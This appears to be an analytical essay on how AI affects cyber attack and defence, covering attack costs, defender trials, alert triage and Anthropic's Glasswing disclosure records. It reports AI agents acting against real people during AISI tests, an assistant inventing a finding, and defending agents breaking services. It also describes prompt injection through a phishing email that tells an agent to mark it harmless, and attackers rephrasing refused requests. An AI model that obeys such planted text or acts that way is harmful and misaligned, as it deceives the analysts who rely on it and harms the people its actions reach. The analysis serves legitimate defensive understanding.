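The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

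*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it matters little for current models, whose horizons are well past that range.

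The most serious objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolated horizons were estimated from a general index of AI ability, so the comparison counts against them more than against METR's own measurements. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results a computer can check, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

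This objection probably applies more to defenders' work than to attackers'. A model can check whether an exploit works by running it. A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, satisfy a maintainer, and then be tested by each organisation and installed during a planned outage. If AI is best at tasks with an immediate, automatic check, it should speed up writing exploits more than installing patches.

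### The cost of an attack

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median American security analyst earns about $62 an hour, so $168 would pay for less than three hours of an analyst's time.

Murphy and Stone's argument about small firms depends on this cost. In the earlier example, a successful break-in earned $40,000, so an attacker paying $168 per attempt would break even if about one attempt in 240 succeeded. The real cost is higher because somebody still has to choose targets, gain initial access and collect the money, and these jobs may take more human time than the break-in.

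Finding a new kind of weakness costs far more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Governments and large criminal groups can afford that, but most criminals would not spend that much on a search that might fail.

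These prices are falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for the HAWK attack, the same work would cost about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two. Epoch's estimate is not specific to security, but the Zero Energy results fit it. GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. At Epoch's rate, the cost would have fallen by about 40% in that time, but it fell by 61%, though the setup error may explain some of the difference. Defenders also benefit from lower prices, but only in the parts of their work that AI can do.

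Safeguards also affect how many attackers can use such models. When OpenAI tested whether people could trick its models into giving forbidden help with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still rephrase a refused request many times unless the company notices and closes the account.

### Help for human attackers

In all of these tests the AI works alone. None compares attackers who have AI help with attackers who don't, so the tests are only indirect evidence of how much AI helps a human attacker.

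A novice who could not take over any company network alone would succeed with the model's help about as often as the model does by itself, provided the novice can get past its safeguards. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May succeeded in 60% of its attempts on The Last Ones. An expert mainly saves time. If an expert let that model try first and did the 20 hours of work only when it failed, the average time would fall to 8 hours, not counting time spent supervising the model. So AI could increase the number of attackers by helping novices, and it lets each expert attack more organisations.

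In *ExploitBench*, skilled coaching reduced the time and money models needed, but a lack of coaching did not seem to be what held them back. If the same is true elsewhere, an expert operator makes a capable model faster and cheaper but not much more capable, and novices are at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

### Defenders who are watching

Nobody defended the networks in AISI's ranges, so a model's failed attempts used up only computing time. A model with a 30% chance of completing Cooling Tower has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In a monitored company, staff who noticed the first attempt could close the route and look for the intruder. AISI wrote in May that its evidence could not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, and that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

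In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured the ability to avoid detection separately from other attack skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On avoiding detection it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Avoiding detection may be the skill that improves most slowly, and it matters most in long operations like the ten-step intrusion described earlier.

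Detection is a risk to an attacker only if the victim has someone watching for attacks. Results from undefended test ranges therefore probably apply fairly directly to the many British businesses that are unsure how to detect malware, and much less to a bank with analysts on duty all night.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Both results can hold if the hardened targets were better defended than Zero Energy, which follows many recommended practices, though that does not necessarily make it fully hardened. The difference matters for OpenAI's rating of the model because OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk, Critical, partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI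 said its results supported that rating.

The tests on these ranges also end when the model controls the network, but a criminal still has to make money from that access. A ransomware gang, for example, has to find data the victim cannot do without, encrypt it, negotiate and launder the payment. A victim with good backups may refuse to pay.

Limits on internet access may make models look weaker in these tests than they are. AISI used to give AI agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs the agents used it to act against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had tightened its limits on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Criminals have no reason to accept such limits, so their models can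 look up documentation and download tools during an attack.

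## Trials and surveys of AI tools in defenders' hands

How much AI raises a defender's output per hour depends on the task. The evidence of gains is good for finding flaws, fair for sorting alerts and investigating incidents, and poor for writing patches that a maintainer would accept.

### Finding and patching planted flaws

The most ambitious test on the defenders' side is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ended in August 2025. In the final, described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven teams entered automated systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl. They wrote most of the flaws by hand as variations on old ones, so that models could not recall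 them from training data.

Most of the systems combined a language model with a fuzzer, an older kind of tool. The language model read the code, listed places that looked faulty and wrote short programs to generate awkward inputs. The fuzzer then fed the target thousands of variations of those inputs until it crashed, which proved that the flaw was real. A patch scored only if it stopped the crash and left the program working, and the organisers checked each patch against the crashing inputs that any team had found.

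DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first announced 77% and 61%, figures that still circulate, because it had counted 70 planted flaws instead of 63. The original and corrected percentages both combine the results of all seven teams, so a company that runs one of the systems should expect less. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per competition task.

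The competition was easier for the systems than working with real maintainers would be. A team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, whereas a maintainer who receives as many false reports as true ones loses hours on each false one. The organisers also supplied test programs that showed the systems where to feed in data, and the patches did not need a maintainer's approval.

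The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Eighteen flaws are too few to show that C is much harder to patch, but the question matters because much of the internet's basic software, including curl and the Linux kernel, is written in C.

Models have improved greatly since then. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that cochise, a research tool that tests networks by attacking them, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models released around November 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's programme had shown that AI could find thousands of flaws in real software. The 2025 contest is still informative about patching, because the systems found more flaws than they fixed even though a patch earned three times as many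 points as proof of a flaw.

### People who patch with an assistant

Much less is known about how AI affects the work of people who write patches. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) gave eight PhD students 20 minutes per task to find and repair flaws in Python code from real projects, sometimes with an AI assistant. The students averaged 13.8 minutes with the assistant, 11% less than the 15.6 minutes they took without it. Their patches passed the ordinary tests about equally often, 50% of the time with the assistant and 56% without.

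Biolo and colleagues used security tests that the students never saw to check for what they call fake fixes, patches that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. For example, if the visible test tries to steal a file by requesting one forbidden path, a patch that blocks only that path will pass, but an attacker can still get in by requesting a different one. The researchers found two fake fixes among the 16 patches written by hand and none among the 16 written with AI help, although they had expected more with AI.

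With so few patches, chance could easily account for that. The students also used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants. The study was a pilot for a planned trial with 60 freelance developers.

People also write incomplete patches. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a benchmark run in which AI agents found 18 past patches that had not fully removed the flaw and 34 previously unknown flaws. A fair trial of AI patches has to compare them with patches people write under the same pressure, as Biolo and colleagues do.

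### Attack and defence at the same time

In the AI Cyber Challenge, nobody tried to break into the programs while the systems repaired them. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. For 15 minutes, each team ran one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The matches produced 46 results each for attack and defence.

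The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 cases (54.3%), while the attacking agents gained entry in 13 (28.3%). Chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. But a company does not count a defence as successful if the repair takes its website offline, so the researchers applied stricter definitions:

| Result | Cases out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained entry | 13 | 28.3% |
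| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept every service running throughout | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did all that and let nobody in | 7 | 15.2% |

More than half of the patches drop out at the third row. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and cut off services that should have stayed up. In the full match results, machines with a patch kept perfect uptime in 11 of 25 cases, compared with 14 of 21 for machines without one. The sample is small enough that this difference could be chance, but IT departments face the same trade-off between security and uptime whenever they rush a patch.

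The last row is lower because an intruder can get in before the defender patches, or through a second flaw. Four of the 11 defenders who kept everything running were broken into anyway. The row's standard is also very strict. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but most of those do not count because the defender had patched nothing or had interrupted a service.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defence were about equally hard once defenders had to keep services running. Their data are also consistent with a sizeable advantage for either side. The difference in success rates between gaining entry and defending while keeping services running could plausibly lie anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defender's favour to 22 in the attacker's.

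The set-up probably helped the defenders. They started with full administrator access, while the attackers had only a network address, and 15 minutes is short for a break-in that takes several steps. People also had to step in when agents got stuck. Alias Robotics, the firm that developed the agent software, employed some of the researchers. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes follow-up matches of 20 minutes on ten machines, in which attackers again had very little success. Since then, models have become far better at long attacks, as the results on AISI's ranges show, so the 2025 balance may no longer hold.

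### Sorting alerts and investigating incidents

Most security staff spend more time on alerts than on code, and researchers have had real analysts test AI assistants for this work. Microsoft ran two of the studies on its own products. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares organisations that adopted an AI assistant, before and after adoption, with similar organisations that did not. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a randomised study with Dropzone AI, whose product the participants used. The Alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content of the research.

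The fourth study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026), had public funding. The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report, then let experienced colleagues use it for four months.

| Trial | Participants | Speed | Accuracy | Funding or tool |
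|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues | 89 adopters and 88 other organisations; 95,522 incidents | 30% less time per incident in the third month | No figure | Microsoft's own tool |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people, two simulated alerts | 45% and 61% faster | 22% and 29% higher | Dropzone AI's tool |
| Bono | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 70% to 88% of malicious emails found, against 79% without AI | Microsoft's own tool |
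| Banstola and colleagues | Six analysts, 108 tickets | 30% to 50% less time per ticket, estimated | No independent check | US science and naval research agencies |

The time savings are fairly consistent, except in the email trial. An analyst who needs 30% to 50% less time per ticket can close 1.4 to 2 times as many in the same hours. But that gain applies only to time spent on tickets, and Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that analysts spend 2.7 hours a day resolving incidents. A 30% saving on that is about 50 minutes, or a tenth of an eight-hour day.

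Microsoft's before-and-after study found no clear effect in the first two months, and its third-month result is only just statistically significant. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that companies that buy an assistant may also be those with growing security budgets. Each person in the Alliance's study handled two simulated alerts, so the study cannot show how people work after months with the tool.

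Banstola and colleagues had no record of how long tickets took before the assistant was introduced, so they relied on the analysts' estimates. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the assistant, and estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. That analyst still believed the assistant saved ten minutes per ticket. The timer kept running during interruptions, so the analyst's working time was shorter than 20.6 minutes by an unknown amount.

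The email trial had by far the largest gain, and Bono attributes about four-fifths of it to analysts having fewer emails to read. Microsoft's agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. When analysts in the trial read the whole queue, they took 50.5 seconds per email with the agent's verdicts and 56.9 without, a difference that chance could explain.

This works well if the agent rarely clears a malicious email. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the trial, so Bono introduced errors by attaching false verdicts to some emails. If the agent were right about 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's own measurements, one in five malicious emails would never reach a person. Analysts working alone also miss some, and in that scenario the two approaches found about the same share.

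AI agents can also investigate an incident from start to finish. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent examined 794 cases and recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97.1%), but raised a false alarm on 85 of the 319 harmless cases. According to the paper, experienced analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless cases. Those ranges come from general operational data, because no analysts worked through the same cases.

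In the test, 60% of cases were attacks, but in most security centres nearly all alerts are harmless. If ten of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, the agent would catch nine or ten and raise about 264 false alarms, leaving staff some 27 to dismiss for every attack caught. At ten minutes per alert, staff would still need only about 46 hours to check the flagged alerts, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000.

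### Time that moves to checking

Survey results are less clear. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 856 security professionals who use AI in their jobs. Asked about the past year, 35% said they had spent less time on hands-on tasks, 32% said they had spent more and 33% saw no change. In addition, 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output, and 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust it or act on it.

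This is consistent with the trials. If an assistant halves the time per alert while the number of alerts doubles, analysts handle twice as many alerts in the same total time. ISC2 asked people whether they spent more or less time on tasks, but not how many hours they had gained or lost or how much work they completed. The answers do show that checking AI has become a substantial job. In addition, 39% said they spent more time overseeing security systems, while 30% said they spent less.

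Respondents had good reason to check AI results, since ISC2 reports that 89% worked at organisations where an AI recommendation had led to a wrong outcome. Even so, 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI results without fully understanding how the AI had reached them. Half said the person who made the decision was accountable if the AI was wrong.

The extra checking appears to be stressful for some workers. Among the 32% whose stress had risen because of AI, 74% spent more time reviewing its output, compared with 57% among the 48% whose stress had fallen. ISC2 sells certifications, so it has an interest in emphasising human judgement, but these figures come from respondents' accounts of their own work.

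### Why human review limits the gain

Review sets a ceiling on what faster tools can do. Suppose that a task takes r hours of human review and w hours of other work, that AI does the other work s times as fast, and that a share p of its results are good enough to accept. If every rejected result means another full round, then:

hours per accepted patch = (r + w/s) / p

The imaginary seven-person team described earlier has 70 hours a week, needs ten hours per report and receives nine reports a week. If three of the ten hours are review and every patch is right, doing the other seven hours of work twice as fast cuts the time per report to 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 hours. Doing it ten times as fast cuts the time to 3.7 hours, and doing it instantly cuts it to 3.

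| Speed of the other work | Reports a week, if every patch is right | Reports a week, if half are right |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 7.0 | – |
| Twice as fast | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Ten times as fast | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Instant | 23.3 | 11.7 |

This team can't complete more than 23.3 reports a week while people spend three hours reviewing each one, however much the tools improve. Speeding up the rest of the work from twice as fast to ten times as fast adds about eight reports a week, and making it instant adds only about four more.

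Wrong patches reduce the team's output more than slow ones do. With a tool that doubles the team's speed but is right half the time, the team clears 5.4 reports a week, fewer than by hand. Even at ten times the speed, the team clears fewer reports than by hand if fewer than 37% of patches are right. The calculation somewhat understates the tool's benefit, because a reviewer who has rejected one patch already understands the flaw and will judge the next one faster. It also overstates the benefit by assuming that reviewers catch every bad patch.

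A team that receives nine reports a week keeps up if it clears 10.8 a week but falls behind if it clears 5.4. When a team chooses between tools, the share of patches it can accept therefore matters more than how quickly the tool writes them.

One way to raise the ceiling is to make each check shorter. The university's analysts hardly used Banstola and colleagues' assistant in its first month, although its text was correct. They did not trust a written claim that a reputation service had flagged an address, and one of them looked everything up again by hand. The researchers then had the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so analysts could confirm a finding by looking at the screenshot. The assistant's reasoning did not change, but in the last four weeks of the study analysts used it for 48% of tickets. The researchers also made other changes, including a better report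 layout, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

A patch is harder to confirm at a glance, because only someone who knows the program can judge whether the patch breaks an unusual set-up. Local knowledge was also often decisive for the university's alerts. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious elsewhere but is ordinary on a campus where many students use their own devices. The analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67%.

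The other way is to leave some items unreviewed, as Microsoft does with emails that its agent judges harmless. Errors with emails often have limited consequences, and a company can tolerate some. Few maintainers of a cryptography library used in billions of devices would let patches skip review in the same way, though they might for a correction to a misspelt error message. Sorting patches by risk would free reviewers for the dangerous ones.

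Reviewing the AI's work also takes experienced analysts, who are the scarcest. Managers at the university's security centre gave the assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because beginners would be more likely to miss its mistakes. In ISC2's survey, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, and 62% did not believe it had reduced the need for basic security skills. If employers hired fewer beginners now, there would be a shortage of experienced reviewers later, when there is more to review.

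### Errors that people miss and attacks on the agents

Human review of an AI agent's verdicts is only worthwhile if the reviewer can disagree with the agent. In Bono's trial, the agent was set up to wrongly clear some malicious emails. Analysts working without AI missed 17% of these emails, while analysts who could see the agent's false verdict missed 46%. The analysts with AI were more careful when the agent raised an alarm, and were no more likely than those without it to accept a false alarm.

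Bono argues against showing people the emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it anyway. That is a sensible way to save time, but the same tendency means that a company cannot treat a quick human glance at the AI's verdict as a second line of defence. A better safeguard would be to have analysts judge a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict, which would measure how often the agent is wrong.

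At the university, analysts found one clear case in which the assistant invented a finding, a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its searches. It looked no different from the genuine findings in the draft, and an analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. In two other errors, the assistant called a tool incorrectly. These produced visible error messages and were much less dangerous.

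Attackers can also cause such errors on purpose. Happe and colleagues point out that AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A defending agent reads a lot of material written by attackers, including emails, file names and web pages. A phishing email could claim to be part of an approved security exercise and tell the agent to mark it as harmless. If the agent obeys, and the company has set it to close harmless emails by itself, no person sees the message. Bono's trial used emails that Microsoft's employees had reported in the normal course of work, so the results do not show how the agent would cope with a sender trying to fool it.

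The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant a fixed set of read-only functions, so a misled assistant could at worst waste an analyst's time or draft a wrong report. The agents in the 15-minute matches had full control of the machines they defended, and they broke services even without an attacker's encouragement. Read-only access is much safer, but someone else then has to install the patch or disconnect the infected computer.

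## Disclosure records: flaws found by AI and flaws fixed

Trials can time a single task, but they can't show whether maintainers can keep up with real flaws that AI finds in bulk. The fullest public records on that come from Project Glasswing and related scanning. Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about fifty organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and CyberScoop reported in June that about 150 more were joining.

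These partners mostly search their own products and publish little about the results. Anthropic also runs its models over open-source projects and reports what they find to the maintainers. Outsiders can follow this work through Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of totals and its ledger, which has one entry per finding.

A ledger entry at first contains little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company did not alter them. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes.

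### From candidate to patch

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that the model reports before anyone has checked them. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) had examined 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. Only 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Most of the rest were real flaws that were less serious than their ratings.

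The dashboard also gives totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied much of its original text to a security mailing list, and VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* preserves the early figures on checking. Set beside the November update, they show how fast each step moved over 23 weeks:

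| Step, all severities | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Candidates that outside firms checked | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Candidates that the firms found to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Anthropic sends many reports without the outside check. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 came straight from Anthropic, often because the maintainers had asked for every finding. An outside firm had confirmed the other 1,862 first. That leaves more than 4,000 confirmed findings unreported. Some are duplicates that need no report, but Anthropic says it is holding back many of the others because it lacks the capacity to report them.

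Maintainers' backlog also grew, from 1,499 reported flaws without a patch in May to 4,458 in November. Not all of these need a patch, since maintainers also reject some reports, and the dashboard has no total for rejections. The queue grew by 149 reports a week, while patches removed 23. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly, and its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits it to agreeing on a pace that each project can sustain.

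Anthropic's queue of unchecked candidates is longer still. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck calculated that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to pass on everything it had found by May. The firms have sped up since then, but the model has kept finding more. At 191 checks a week, they would need just over three years to get through the 31,590 candidates waiting in November, even if the model found nothing new. They take the most serious candidates first, so the delay matters less than the length of the queue suggests.

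### Fixes in the ledger and on the dashboard

Garrity's November update for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives much worse figures than the table, with 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. By this count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since 8 September.

Garrity took the 217 from the ledger, where it is the number of entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's 629, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, even if they never answered the report. The two figures have disagreed from the start. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed the mismatch in September:

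| Measure | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries with the status "fixed" | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Flaws patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between September and November, the number of fixes rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard. Anthropic has not explained the difference. The most likely reason is that a ledger entry changes status only when the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch.

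VulnCheck's own tracking supports the higher number. By 9 November it had found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, up from 300 in late September according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Projects usually publish a CVE around the time they release the patch, so the ledger, which lists only 217 fixes, is probably out of date.

The comparison is still loose. Garrity collects credits from CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux kernel changes as well as from the ledger, so the 442 may include flaws that Anthropic's researchers found in other work. VulnCheck reported in April that 75 CVEs mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers and only one named Glasswing. A single finding can also receive two CVEs, as at least four on Anthropic's list did. These cases alone cannot explain the gap between 442 and 217, and the ledger almost certainly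 lags.

In October Anthropic gave a far larger figure, at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning between April and October. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that more than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical, and that this was probably an undercount because only some partners were surveyed. The 129,000 are the partners' findings, and no outsider can check them. They outnumber all the CVEs published worldwide in the first ten months of the year, so most cannot have their own public entry. Companies often fix flaws in internal systems and online services without publishing anything.

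The numbers in circulation therefore count quite different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that Glasswing partners verified, April to July |
| 37,966 | Unchecked and checked candidates from Anthropic's open-source scanning |
| 7,349 | Ledger entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings |
| 5,087 | Flaws that Anthropic and its firms reported to open-source maintainers |
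| 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers patched |
| 442 | CVEs that credit Anthropic, by VulnCheck's count |
| 217 | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" |

VulnCheck describes the 7,349 ledger entries as findings "made public", but for most of them the public can see little more than a hash and a status. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) divides 217 by 37,966, which gives about 0.6%. That percentage is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they have never seen most of the 37,966. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports maintainers did receive, double the 6% of May but still a low share.

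### Whether the findings hold up

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of checked findings that the outside firms judged to be real. The rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, while the number of duplicates and withdrawn findings in the ledger grew.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) resolves most of the apparent contradiction. The rate measures whether a bug exists, so it includes duplicates of earlier reports and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. It also covers only the 6,376 findings that firms examined, about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

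Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,654 in two months. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, and as withdrawn when the project already knew about the bug, so most of the 1,654 were flaws that its models had found more than once. The increase therefore doesn't prove Garrity's September warning that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's findings sat waiting, although Garrity saw it as proof. Repeat findings are hardly better for the maintainers, since Anthropic admits it reported many of them before noticing they were duplicates. It then removed them from its totals, which is why the number of reports was lower in November than in October.

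Other entries in the ledger lend some support to Garrity's worry about waiting. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, and another finder, AISLE, had supplied a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

The strongest evidence against the 94.2% figure comes from curl. In the spring, Anthropic sent the project five findings from Mythos Preview that it considered confirmed. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a low-severity vulnerability. By 6 November Anthropic had sent 45 more reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg reviewed publicly, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were undecided. Excluding the undecided reports, curl rejected about three in four.

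Those reports came through OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened in October. Projects that sign up receive the model's reports without any human check, because people had managed to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to the maintainers. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

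Anthropic's own test of an early version of the scanner had much better results than curl did. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, examined 97 findings rated high or critical by the scanner, across 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 to be genuine duplicates and one to be invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose library encrypts much of the world's web traffic, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit.

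These results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers judged whether a bug was real and serious in general, while maintainers judge whether it breaks a promise their project makes. If a library crashes only when the programmer using it passes it invalid input, a tester may call that a real flaw, while the maintainer may reply that the library never promised to handle such input. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. curl may also be an unusually hard case because so many people and tools have already searched it, leaving few serious flaws to find. No other project has published an equally detailed account of its Anthropic reports, so nobody knows whether curl or OpenSSL is more typical.

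Severity ratings follow the same pattern. In September Garrity examined the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers' ratings exist only for flaws they have dealt with, which may not be typical. The outside firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88% of the 1,868 findings that the dashboard compares. Outside review therefore removes false reports but does much less to reproduce the maintainer's view of what is dangerous. When nine out of ten reports in a queue are marked urgent, the team has to take time to sort them itself.

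### Anthropic's explanations for the few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so patches were still on their way. Some projects patch flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic was probably missing some of these patches because it has to search for them with Claude. Maintainers were also overloaded before the new reports arrived.

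The first explanation can be checked against later figures. By November, the number of patches for flaws of all severities had risen more than sixfold, to 629. But even if all 629 had addressed the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 turned out to be duplicates or mistakes and needed no patch, but the rest had gone unpatched well beyond the 90 days.

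Maintainers have probably patched some of the flaws in the 4,458 outstanding reports without saying so. Such silent patches could not plausibly account for most of those reports, though, because Anthropic looks for patches whether or not a maintainer replies. Overload is the explanation that has held up best. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, about 71% of the total, and patched 629. Most reports are evidently being read, and the work slows down at some point after that.

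The security writer Bruce Schneier distrusted the whole account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic would not release details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

The complaint about details was fair at the time. Anthropic started the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September, although ten findings had passed the 90-day mark without publication by early June. Since then the company has published descriptions of many flaws, which anyone can check against the hashes. Schneier's objection still holds for the 129,000 flaws at partner companies, which have no public record.

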